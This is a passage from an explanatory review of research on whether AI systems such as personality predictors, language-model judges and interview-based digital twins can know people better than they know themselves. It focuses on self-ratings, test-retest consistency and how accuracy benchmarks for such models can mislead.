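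Evidence from other studies is mixed. According to W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, acquaintances in the 1996 study by Kolar and colleagues were more accurate than the self in nearly every comparison. This was true of assertiveness and talkativeness, as the model would predict, but also of feeling victimised by life, an inner state. In the four-day recordings, others were more accurate about more desirable behaviours, but their accuracy did not detectably depend on how visible a behaviour was. Vazire and Mehl considered 20 behaviours too few to settle the matter. In *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, Beer and Vazire (2017) recorded 87 people over two days and found that self-ratings and ratings by people who knew them both had some validity for most traits, though the effects were modest.

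People also know something about how their behaviour changes from hour to hour. In Sun and Vazire's *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?* (2019), 248 people wore recorders for a week and rated their current behaviour four times a day. Observers then rated the same moments from the recordings. People noticed when they were being more or less extraverted or conscientious, and probably when they were more neurotic. The evidence was weaker for agreeableness, so someone may not realise they are being unpleasant. This fits the idea that people struggle to judge themselves on traits that matter to their self-image.

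### Grades, job performance and health

The largest body of evidence comes from *An other perspective on personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010), a meta-analysis that combined ratings of 44,178 people from 263 samples. Other people's ratings of a person's personality predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than the person's own ratings did, and they added information that the self-ratings did not contain.

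Other people may have an advantage in predicting job performance when it is measured by a supervisor's opinion, because that opinion is also an outsider's view. Two medical studies that Vazire and Mehl cite avoid this problem. In one, spouses' ratings of how well heart-failure patients could cope predicted who would survive the next four years, even after the researchers accounted for the patients' own ratings. In the other, spouses' ratings of patients' hostility predicted the amount of calcium in the patients' coronary arteries, a risk factor for heart disease, but the patients' own ratings did not.

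Connelly and Ones also found that more frequent contact made ratings somewhat more accurate, but that accuracy improved substantially only with a close personal relationship. Closeness helped most with traits that are hard to see, such as emotional stability, and very little with value-laden ones such as agreeableness. Similarly, an AI assistant that helps someone with spreadsheets every day might learn less about their fears than one they confide in once a month.

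### Facebook Likes and the limit of self-ratings

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) is the best-known comparison between a computer and human judges of personality. It used data from 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. The computer's judgements were based on their Facebook Likes, the pages for things such as films, brands and places that they had publicly marked as liked. The computer's scores correlated with the volunteers' self-ratings at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for ratings by their Facebook friends.

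The model is simpler than a chatbot. Researchers start from a table with a row for each person and a column for each page that anyone has liked. They compress the columns into a smaller number of scores and fit a regression that estimates each person's questionnaire result from these scores. They then test the regression on people whose answers they did not use to fit it.

Bleidorn and Hopwood (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Advance Personality Assessment and Theory*, point out that the comparison with friends was unequal because the researchers had trained the computer, but not the friends, to match self-ratings. The friends also had only a 10-item questionnaire. Much of the computer's lead came from a single trait, openness.

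A more basic problem is that a comparison like this cannot show that the computer knows people better than they know themselves. It treats each person's self-rating as the truth, so the self has a perfect score by definition, and any disagreement counts as the judge's mistake. Suppose that

self-rating = true trait + error

and that the errors are unrelated to the trait. A judge who knew everybody's true trait exactly would then correlate with the self-ratings at

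√(variance of trait ÷ (variance of trait + variance of error))

If judges are scored by how well their ratings correlate with people's self-ratings, a judge who knew the trait exactly would score √(1 ÷ 1.5), or about 0.82, when the errors in self-ratings are unrelated to the trait and have half its variance. A judge who repeated every mistake that people make about themselves would score 1. So if a quarrelsome person rates themselves low on irritability, a judge who correctly rates them high is marked down relative to one who also rates them low.

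A computer trained on self-ratings could still be more accurate than the self-ratings themselves. One person's mistake about themselves has little effect on a regression fitted to tens of thousands of people, and mistakes unrelated to what people like will largely cancel out. But people who like the same pages may also flatter themselves in the same way, and the computer would learn that bias. Only an outcome that is independent of the self-ratings can show whether the computer is more accurate.

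Youyou and colleagues found that the computer's scores predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than friends' ratings did. The scores also predicted some outcomes better than people's self-rated personality did. Bleidorn and Hopwood's examples of these are the size of people's social networks and their activity on them.

These results bear on the claim, but the two examples support it only weakly. Liking pages is an activity on a social network, so the computer's evidence overlapped with what it was predicting. The comparison also represented the volunteers only by their five trait scores. Nobody compared the computer with the volunteers' direct answers about how many online friends they had or how often they posted. People can know these things even if they describe their own extraversion vaguely.

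Bleidorn and Hopwood also doubt that the computer was measuring personality, since it may have picked up interests or motives that tend to accompany a trait. People who liked "Hello Kitty", for example, tended to be younger, more open to experience, and less conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable.

### Language models as judges of personality

Large language models can judge personality without training on Likes. Researchers give a model something that a person wrote or said and ask it to score the person's traits, often zero-shot, meaning without special training for the task. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Facebook posts. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports that the models' scores correlated with self-ratings at 0.29 to 0.33 in that study, and at 0.25 to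 0.40 in a study by Piastra and Catellani that used other written texts. In Piastra and Catellani's study, the model's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right.

Results from speech vary more. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) found that correlations between predictions from interview transcripts and questionnaire scores were all below 0.26, and asking the model to reason step by step made little difference. *From Tasks to Traits* (2026) used Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, to judge 363 people from short online group discussions. The model's scores correlated with the participants' results on trait tests at 0.07 to 0.20. Trained human raters who read 100 of the transcripts had lower correlations for most traits, so the discussions may have revealed little about the people in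 them.

The University of Michigan psychologist Aidan Wright and colleagues got much stronger results in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026). They used recordings in which more than 160 people either said whatever was on their mind or kept a daily video diary. Seven commercial language models scored the speakers' Big Five traits from their words. The models' scores agreed with the speakers' self-ratings at least as well as ratings by friends and family typically do in other research, and the average of the models' scores agreed best. By contrast, *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that zero-shot models matched self-ratings least well and that more customised models did better. How well a model does may therefore depend heavily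 on what people were asked to talk about and which model scores it.

The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, which announced Wright's results, suggests that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. It later says that the study did not compare the models with friends or family, and that it relied on people's ratings of themselves. The research on Likes is also limited by its reliance on self-ratings. The models also worked from the speakers' own words. If someone thinks of themselves as calm and talks that way in a diary, a model could match their questionnaire by reproducing that self-description, whether or not it is accurate.

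Some researchers also check a model's scores against other people's judgements. *Personality Auto-Scoring with Large Language Models* compared a model's scores for 521 people with both self-ratings and ratings by human coders. In job interviews, the model agreed more closely with the coders when its instructions drew on a psychological theory of how people judge personality. But the coders judged the same interviews, so agreement with them cannot show whether the model was right about how these people behave elsewhere.

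Wright and colleagues also looked beyond the questionnaires and found that the models' scores predicted people's emotions, stress and social behaviour, and whether they had received a mental health diagnosis or sought treatment. This is evidence that the models had detected something real. But people generally know whether they have sought treatment, so predicting it from a diary doesn't show that a model knows them better than they do. The university says researchers don't yet know whether AI could predict major outcomes in relationships, education, health or careers better than people's own reports.

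## Test-retest consistency as a yardstick

People do not always answer the same question the same way. Someone who ticks "very happy" on a survey today may tick "pretty happy" in two weeks, although nothing in their life has changed. This makes 100% accuracy an unreasonable target for a digital twin, which is a model given data about one real person and asked to answer or act as that person would. Many researchers therefore compare the twin's accuracy with the person's test-retest consistency, which is how often the person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later.

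### Normalised accuracy

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. For each person, the researchers calculated

normalised accuracy = share of first answers the twin matches ÷ share of first answers the person repeats

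On average, the twins matched 68.85% of the participants' answers, and the participants repeated 81.25% of their own answers two weeks later, which gave a normalised accuracy of 0.85. A score of 1 would mean that the twin matched a person's answers as often as the person repeated them.

The reason for the division is that nobody should be expected to match a person's answers better than the person does. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) therefore describes self-consistency as a ceiling. Some adjustment for it is reasonable, because otherwise a twin would lose points when a question is vague. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared 68 questions and found that models tended to do worse on the ones that people answered less consistently (a rank correlation of 0.64).

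Consistency also depends on what counts as the same answer. When 200 of Park's participants repeated a Big Five questionnaire, they gave exactly the same answer to only 58% of the items, but their trait scores on the two occasions correlated at 0.88. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building twins of more than 2,000 people, gives partial credit for close answers, so answering 6 and then 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Its average consistency of 81.72% is therefore not comparable to Park's 81.25%, which counts only exact matches on the General Social Survey.

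### Why consistency is not a ceiling

Suppose that a person picks option i with probability p_i every time they see a question, and that their answers on two occasions are independent. They pick option i both times with probability p_i², so the chance that their two answers agree is

consistency = Σ p_i²

A model that always guesses the person's likeliest option is right with probability max p_i. This can never be smaller than the person's consistency. Each p_i² is at most p_i × max p_i, and the probabilities add up to 1, so

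Σ p_i² ≤ max p_i

Take someone who says "yes" to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time. Their two answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that always says "yes" is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80 ÷ 0.68 = 1.18. The table gives the same calculation for other people:

| Chance of the usual answer | Consistency | Accuracy of always guessing the usual answer | Normalised accuracy |
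|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1.21 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A model can therefore score above 1 just by predicting the person's usual answer every time. The person may know that answer just as well but sometimes give a different one.

A score of exactly 1 is also less impressive than it sounds. If a person gives their usual answer to each question 80% of the time, a model scores 1 by guessing the usual answer to 80% of the questions and the other answer to the rest. It would score 0.85 by guessing the usual answer to only 63% of them, and 0.74 by tossing a coin.

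A person's consistency still limits how accurately a model can predict their answers. Consistency includes the square of max p_i, the best possible accuracy, so that accuracy can't exceed the square root of consistency. In a 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview, and participants repeated 79.5% of their answers to the other 150. A model that knew everyone's usual answers would then be right between 79.5% and 89% of the time. Average consistency alone isn't enough to determine where in this range the model would fall. It would be near the bottom if people answered some questions almost at random and the others with complete consistency, and nearer the top if they occasionally wavered on all of them.

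The same mistake is common in research where several people label the same data, such as medical notes, and researchers treat the labellers' agreement as the upper limit on a model's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* to show that a model can agree with a labeller more often than two labellers agree with each other, especially when the labellers are noisy. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites a case from that work in which models scored 67% and people 57% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

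### The person's own forecast as the rival

Normalised accuracy compares a forecast with a second sample of the person's behaviour. The model predicts what the person said, while the person retaking the survey simply answers the questions again, perhaps in a different mood, without trying to predict anything.

A fairer comparison is between the model's prediction and the person's own forecast. Researchers could ask, "If we asked you this question again in two weeks, which answer would you most probably give?" The person who says "yes" 80% of the time, and knows it, would forecast "yes" and be right as often as the model, so the model's apparent lead of 18% would disappear. If the person forecast "no", the model would have a real advantage, because it would have predicted their usual answer when they could not.

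In this design, the second answer is the criterion. Park's participants repeated their answers but did not forecast them, so a twin that scored above 1 in that study would not have beaten anyone's self-forecast. People may forecast their answers badly, particularly on questions about generosity or hard work, where the studies of charity and deadlines found them too optimistic. They might also match their second answer to their forecast because they remember making it. To check for this, researchers could ask only half the participants for forecasts and see whether that half answers differently in the second session.

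### Memory, changes of mind and time

The derivation above assumed that two answers from the same person are independent. If people remember what they ticked and tick it again, their consistency goes up. Suppose they repeat a share m of their answers from memory and answer the rest afresh:

consistency = m + (1 − m) × Σ p_i²

If the person with p = 0.8 remembers half of their answers, their consistency rises from 0.68 to 0.84. A model that always predicts their usual answer is still right 80% of the time, but its normalised accuracy falls from 1.18 to 0.95. The model now appears to predict the person's answers less well than the person does, although only the person's memory of the survey has changed.

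A real change of mind has the opposite effect. In Park's study, the participants did the interview just before the first survey, and the researchers scored the twins against the participants' answers to that survey. Somebody who changed their political views over the next two weeks would have answered the two surveys less consistently without making their twin less accurate, so the twin's normalised accuracy would have gone up.

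A longer gap between sessions gives people more time to forget their answers, but also more time to change their minds. Park and colleagues compared their participants' consistency over two weeks with reliability estimates from surveys two years apart. The two-week figure was higher for 108 of the 131 shared questions. They took this as a sign that their benchmark was not too lenient, though participants remembering their earlier answers would also have raised the two-week figure.

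*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses human benchmarks with gaps of ten days and two years between sessions. It treats the correlation between people's answers as a lower bound on their reliability, because some people changed their opinions. This is correct only if memory of earlier answers did not raise the correlation more than those changes lowered it. A third session helps to separate random wavering from lasting changes of mind. Wavering lowers the agreement between any two sessions by about the same amount, while lasting changes make the first and third sessions agree less than consecutive ones.

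### Averaging the ratios

Researchers can divide each twin's accuracy by its person's consistency and then average the ratios, or they can divide average accuracy by average consistency. The two methods can give different results. Suppose one twin matches 70% of its person's answers and that person repeats 90% of them, while another twin matches 60% and its person repeats 50%. The individual ratios are 0.78 and 1.20, which average 0.99. Dividing the average accuracy of 65% by the average consistency of 70% gives 0.93. The average of the ratios is higher because the less consistent person has a small denominator.

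Park's revised results contain a larger gap. For twins built from both interviews and surveys, the Big Five trait scores correlated with the participants' own at 0.86 on average, and the participants' two sets of scores correlated at 0.95. Dividing these averages gives 0.91, but the average of the individual ratios was 1.00. Each person's correlation is calculated from only five trait scores, so it can be close to zero for someone whose answers shifted a little, and a few such people can change the average ratio a lot. When researchers measure the size of errors instead of the share of matches, the ratio is undefined for anyone who repeats every answer, because that person's own error is zero.

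### Correcting correlations for unreliable measurement

Psychologists' standard correction for correlations, named after Charles Spearman, treats each answer as a stable part plus random error. The correlation between two sessions then estimates reliability, the share of the variance that is stable. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), this correlation was 0.61 for 49 questions that people in the *Twin-2K-500* dataset answered twice, about four weeks apart. By this estimate, about 61% of the variance in how people differed from the average answer was stable.

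As with self-ratings of personality, even a model that knew the stable part perfectly would reach a correlation of only √0.61, or 0.78. The correction therefore divides by a square root:

corrected r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of the person's answers × reliability of the model's answers)

Normalised correlation, the equivalent of normalised accuracy, overcorrects because it divides by the reliability instead of its square root. With a reliability of 0.61, the perfect model would score 0.78 ÷ 0.61, or 1.28. Among Park's participants, trait scores from interview-based twins correlated with people's own at 0.56. Reliability was 0.86 for the people and 0.98 for the twins, which were run twice to measure it. Spearman's correction uses both reliabilities and raises the correlation to 0.61, while dividing by 0.86 would give 0.65.

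A corrected correlation estimates how closely a model's predictions track the stable part of a person's answers, rather than how well they would match the person's next answer. It also assumes that errors in the predictions are unrelated to errors in the answers. If someone was miserable on the day of both the interview and the survey, the model could pick up that mood from the interview and match the survey answers, and the corrected correlation would then overstate how well the model captures lasting traits.

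Park and colleagues point out that accuracy has no such correction, though one is possible with a further assumption. *TripScore* (2025), a paper on AI travel planning, assumes that all human judges are equally likely to choose the underlying right answer and that they spread their mistakes evenly over the other options. Its judges agreed with each other 72% of the time, which implies that each chose the right answer about 84% of the time. A model that agreed with individual judges 60% of the time would have chosen the right answer about 69% of the time.

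### What seriously ill patients want

When a patient is unconscious or too confused to decide, doctors often ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. A patient preference predictor is a proposed model that would predict this from the choices of similar patients or, in more personal versions, from things the patient has written. To test how accurate the relatives or the model are, researchers need to know how stable the patient's wishes are.

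*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies of 5,711 patients. Researchers asked the patients at least twice about treatments such as resuscitation, where they wanted to die, or whether they put longer life or comfort first. In 10 of the studies, more than half of the patients changed their answer at least once. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed their answer was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional round of questions.

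Random wavering would produce part of that association. A patient who chooses resuscitation 80% of the time, with no lasting change in their wishes, has a 32% chance of giving different answers over two rounds of questions, 48% over three and 79% over seven. The proportion of patients who ever change their answer is therefore a poor measure of how far preferences have really moved. But some changes had identifiable causes. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment.

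Stability also varies with the question. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. At least 80% gave stable ratings of the importance of goals such as comfort and independence, partly because most people always rated these as important. Only 61% gave stable ratings of the importance of extending life, the preference that matters most for a decision about life support.

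Researchers usually test relatives by describing a medical situation to the patient and separately asking the relative to predict the patient's choice. Here too, the patient's inconsistency limits the relative's score. If patients make their usual choice 80% of the time, a relative who always knows that choice will be right only 80% of the time, and one who is right 70% of the time must know it in about 83% of cases. A predictor should be tested on the same questions and the same patients as the relatives. Otherwise, a difference in their scores could reflect how inconsistent the patients were.

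A useful predictor would have to beat three baselines as well as the relatives. The first is the most common choice in each situation. According to *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, most older patients with several illnesses were willing to have treatments such as resuscitation in their current state of health, but fewer wanted them when they imagined being terminally ill or dependent on others. The second is what the patient said or wrote earlier, and the third is the patient's forecast of what they would want if their health got worse. The added-information test could show whether the predictor improves on all of these together.

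A family deciding about a ventilator needs a predictor's unadjusted accuracy, and normalised accuracy would be a dangerous substitute. If patients repeat their choice about life support 61% of the time, a predictor that is right 61% of the time gets a perfect normalised score of 1, even though it is wrong for 39 patients in every 100.

The later answer is also missing in the cases where doctors would use a predictor, because those patients can no longer answer. Researchers can collect forecasts from the patient, a relative and the model, and then ask the patient again after their health has declined, but only if the patient can still answer. Patients who recover from a period of confusion can say what they would have wanted, though surviving the treatment may have changed their view of it.

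## Digital twins built from interviews and surveys

To build a digital twin, researchers usually ask a person many questions, hide some of the answers from a language model, and have the model predict them from the rest. The method became widely known through Park and colleagues' 2024 report of a normalised accuracy of 0.85. In November 2026 they published a revised study of the same participants using a newer model, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. It shows more clearly where the interviews help or don't.

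### From interview to score

An AI interviewer conducted the two-hour interviews with the 1,052 participants. It asked fixed questions, such as one about the person's life story, and chose follow-up questions based on the replies. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The participants also filled in the surveys, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

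To make a twin from this material, the researchers put a participant's transcript into the context (the text a model reads before it answers) of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with no training. They told the model to imitate the participant and gave it up to four survey questions at a time. They also made twins from other material: a few demographic facts, a paragraph that participants had written about themselves, their survey answers, or the interview and survey answers together.

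The twins answered held-out questions, whose answers the model had not seen. When a twin was given the participant's survey answers, the researchers removed the ones it had to predict, and for the personality test they removed every answer about the same trait. To find the 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, they compared every survey question with every interview question, 54,694 pairs in all. On the remaining 150 survey questions, only exact matches counted.

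The team also tried fine-tuning, which changes a model by training it on examples. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the test questions, then tested it on other participants. Unlike the Claude twins, this model had information about how hundreds of other people with known backgrounds had answered the same questions.

### What the interviews and surveys added

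| Source of the answers | Accuracy on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with both | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned model with both | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

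Predictions based on a person's age, sex, race and politics were about one percentage point more accurate than giving everybody the most common answer, while predictions based on the interview were ten points more accurate than that baseline. Interview and survey twins did equally well overall, but the interview twins were better on work, religion and well-being, and the survey twins were better on attitudes.

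The extra accuracy came from information about the individual. When Park and colleagues asked the model the same questions with no information about anyone, the demographic twins agreed with its answers more often (75%) than with the people they represented (61%). Twins built from both an interview and a survey agreed less often with the model's answers (64%) than with the people they represented (73%). The fine-tuned model's accuracy also depended on personal material, reaching only 62.2% with demographic facts alone.

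Some of this accuracy came from looking up answers in the interviews, which by the team's count stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. In one of the team's examples, a participant mentions being enrolled in school, and the model infers that this person probably has no supervisor at work. This is a good inference, and useful to a researcher who wants to fill in a missing answer, but the participant already knew whether they had a supervisor.

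The twins also needed much less than a two-hour interview. Removing 80% of the transcript at random lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the full transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it only to 68.7%, so the participants' particular way of speaking contributed little. Summaries did more harm in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), where twins made from long surveys did worse with a summary than with the full set of answers.

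Five of the eleven researchers have a stake in companies that simulate people with AI. Three of them founded one such company, Simile, after the data collection but before the revisions. The plan that the team registered in advance did not include the survey-based and fine-tuned twins. Other researchers can check the scores, because the code is public and academics can apply for the survey data.

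### Choices for money and errors of judgement

In the economic games, participants decided, for example, how much money to share with another player or whether to trust someone with it. Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far each forecast was from it on average:

| Forecast of the participant's choices | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
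| Twin with interview and survey | 0.29 |
| The sample's average choice | 0.28 |
| Twin with demographic facts | 0.27 |
| The participant's choices two weeks later | 0.21 |

The interview did not help here. Twins with both kinds of material were no closer to the participants' choices than the sample average was, and their choices correlated less strongly with the participants' choices than the demographic twins' did. The fine-tuned model had a smaller error (0.24), but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

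The twins' choices in the games were too close to the ones that would earn a player the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal what people value and how they see themselves without showing how these shape their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. For the claim that a model knows people better than they know themselves, failing in the games is more serious than missing a few survey answers, because the games were the part of the study where participants had to act. What a participant did on one occasion predicted what they did on the other much better than any twin did.

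*Twin-2K-500* offers more evidence that digital twins behave too sensibly. Its 2,058 participants spent an average of 2.4 hours answering 500 questions in early 2025. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini each person's answers to all but 88 questions, which the participants answered again in a final session. The twins predicted the withheld answers with 71.7% accuracy, which was 88% of the participants' own consistency between the two rounds. With partial credit for close answers, random guessing scored 59.2%. More than a dozen ways of building the twins, including fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning, scored between 68% and 72%.

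Many of the held-out questions came from classic experiments on errors of judgement. In one, participants imagined a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins. In a guessing task, the twins always chose the best strategy, which only about 30% of people did. Another experiment tested whether mentioning a high or low number first would shift estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The number shifted the participants' estimates, but 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54.

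A twin like this would be a poor guide for someone trying to predict their own mistakes. If the person in our example is likely to stay in an unsuitable job because they have spent years in it, a twin that reasons better than they do may forecast that they will leave. This tendency is called the sunk cost fallacy, and in the experiment that tested it, the twins' choices went in the opposite direction from people's.

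### Average effects and individual people

Digital twins can reproduce the overall result of an experiment and still reveal almost nothing about the individual participants. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12 comparisons from the *Twin-2K-500* data. One was a framing experiment, in which people become more willing to gamble when a choice is described in terms of losses instead of gains. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations among the participants and 0.94 among their twins, so the twins appeared to reproduce it.

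Wang and colleagues then tested whether the twins' answers showed which participants, among those who had read the same version, were more willing to gamble. The correlation was 0.003, and the median correlation across the comparisons was 0.028. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a larger study with twins from the same dataset, reported an average correlation of about 0.20, which is still low.

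The two results are compatible because an average does not depend on who gave which answer. Randomly shuffling the twins' answers among participants who read the same version would change the correlation between each person and their own twin, but not the size of the framing effect.

This also limits how far twins can replace people in research. Suppose researchers question a group of people and use twins' answers to make an estimate, such as an average, more precise. If ρ is the correlation between people and their twins, then even with an unlimited number of twins

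largest possible reduction in variance = ρ²

The highest correlation in the 12 comparisons was 0.26, so the largest reduction was 6.7%, about as useful as questioning 7% more people. If a study planned for 1,000 participants and recruited only 900, twins could make up for the missing 100 only if the correlation were at least 0.32 (ρ² above 0.1), which is higher than in any of the 12 comparisons.

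The twins in this analysis ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and many of the experiments had little to do with the participants' profiles. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test that should have suited the twins better, about how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, and included newer models such as GPT-5.4. Newer models and richer profiles improved some scores but did not reliably reduce the number of people researchers would need to question.

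### New situations

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether twins can predict a person's reactions to new situations as accurately as they predict the person's existing opinions. Someone deciding whether to take a job in another city, for example, would want to know how they will react to the move. A chatbot interviewed people about healthcare, surveillance cameras or housing rules and asked for their reasons. After quality checks, the researchers kept 54 participants and 1,742 test questions.

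In the first task, a model read part of someone's interview and predicted their current beliefs, such as whether they thought more accurate technology would raise or lower their support for surveillance cameras. In the second task, the model predicted how the person's opinion would shift if the footage were kept for only two days and checked only after a problem, and how much reasons such as privacy would then matter to them.

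| | Current beliefs | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Best model | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| Participants, two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

The best model was less consistent with the participants than they were with themselves, by 7 points on current beliefs and 17 points on new situations. The second gap is large even though the scoring was lenient, because an answer counted as correct if it was within two points on a 10-point scale or one point on a 5-point scale. The participants' consistency with themselves is uncertain because it was measured in only 13 people. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so current ones might do better.

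Giving the models more of the interview did not reliably improve their accuracy. Using the whole interview instead of five questions and answers raised accuracy on current beliefs by about 5 points, which was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Accuracy on new situations never changed by more than one point. Li and colleagues found that the models' main error was failing to predict that an opinion would change. When the models correctly predicted a change, they usually got its direction right.

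What the models learned about a person on one topic did not carry over to another. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted 63% of a person's answers about new situations when given that person's interview on the same topic, but 45% when the interview was on a different topic. With somebody else's interview on the same topic, it predicted 39%, no better than with demographic facts alone. The model used details about the individual but did not form a general picture of how that person thinks.

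The new situations were also hypothetical. Nobody changed the rules on surveillance footage and then measured opinions again, so participants were predicting how they would react. If someone wrongly believed that a two-day limit would reassure them, a twin had to give the same wrong answer to be scored as correct.

### Answers given years later

Long-running survey panels question the same people year after year, so researchers can use them to test whether twins predict what people say later. They can also test whether twins can be made from existing data. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, using up to 766 answers per person to predict 183 others. The best twins scored 78.8%, with credit for near misses, and their answers correlated with the participants' at up to 0.59. In one set of comparisons, adding personal information raised the model's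 accuracy by 10.8 points.

These results look better than those from purpose-built twins, but the questions were different. Many concerned housing, migration, work and income, where one fact often implies another. All the answers also came from the same survey year. The study therefore shows that a model can fill gaps in a detailed record of someone's present life, which is easier than predicting their future answers.

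Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, made that forecast with a Dutch panel. They built twins from people's answers before 2023 and scored them on the same people's answers from 2023 onward. In the larger of two tests, a model given no personal information picked the right option 47.8% of the time. The best twin, which used Google's Gemini 3 Flash and looked up earlier answers with similar wording, reached 53.6%. The same model scored 51.5% with only background facts such as age and income, so years of survey answers added about two points.

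The twins did best on questions that most people answer alike and on people who answer like most others. They did worst on subjective questions and on people with unusual answer patterns, who would presumably gain the most from an accurate model of themselves. Jia and colleagues did not give the twins in this test the answers people had given to the same recurring survey in earlier years. A person's answer from the year before would have been an obvious and easy forecast to compare with the twins'.

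### When the twin and the person disagree

A twin that matches every answer a person would give today shows that it can imitate them, but not that it knows them better than they know themselves, since they can already give those answers. Predicting their answers two weeks later is also a weak test. In Park's study, copying participants' first answers would have predicted their later ones correctly 79.5% of the time.

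To support the claim, a twin has to beat the person's self-forecast of something they could be wrong about, such as whether they will still be in the new job after a year. When the two forecasts agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. For yes-or-no questions,

twin's accuracy − person's accuracy = d × (2w − 1)

where d is the share of questions on which they disagree and w is the share of those disagreements in which the twin is right. Suppose they disagree on 15 of 100 questions and the twin is right on 12 of the 15. The twin is then 0.15 × (2 × 0.8 − 1), or 9 points, more accurate. Tossing a coin to settle each disagreement would give the twin 12 or more wins only 1.8% of the time, so this would be fairly good evidence. A twin that repeated every self-forecast might be just as accurate as the person, but d would be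 zero and it would have nothing to tell them.

None of these studies compared a twin's forecasts with people's own forecasts of what they would later do. The data in *Twin-2K-500* would allow a modest version of that test. Participants estimated their scores on a set of ability tests with 42 questions, and on average they overestimated them by 12 points. Researchers could have the twins forecast the same scores without seeing the test answers, then check whether the twins or the participants were closer. Before comparing the two, they would have to correct the participants' estimates for optimism.

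The German study of job-seekers shows why this correction matters. When the statistical model predicted that someone would not find a job and the person expected to find one, the model was right about 58% of the time. When the model predicted that someone would find a job and the person did not expect to, the person was right about 60% of the time. In both cases, the more pessimistic forecast was right more often. A twin could therefore be right in most of its disagreements with optimistic people just by making more pessimistic predictions than they do.

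The closest test with language models is the cooperation game studied by Zhang and colleagues, although the models were not twins made from interviews and the students' promises were often strategic. The results can be rearranged to show what happened when a model's forecast contradicted a student's statement. These are approximate averages for the eight models, calculated from their accuracy on kept and broken statements:

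| What the model had | Disagreements in 646 rounds | Model right |
|---|---|---|
| The student's earlier decisions | 227 | 50% |
| Earlier decisions and the dialogue | 53 | 56% |

Given only the record of earlier decisions, the models contradicted the students in about a third of the rounds and were right half the time. Once they could also read the dialogue, they rarely contradicted the students, but were right slightly more often when they did.

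Twins made from interviews may have the same weakness, because almost everything they contain is the person's own account. If the job-seeker in our example tells the interviewer that they always see things through, their twin will probably predict, as they do, that they will stay. A record of what someone has done gives a model more basis for a prediction that differs from the person's own. Park and colleagues suggest adding such records to interviews, for example a log of everyday computer use collected with consent.

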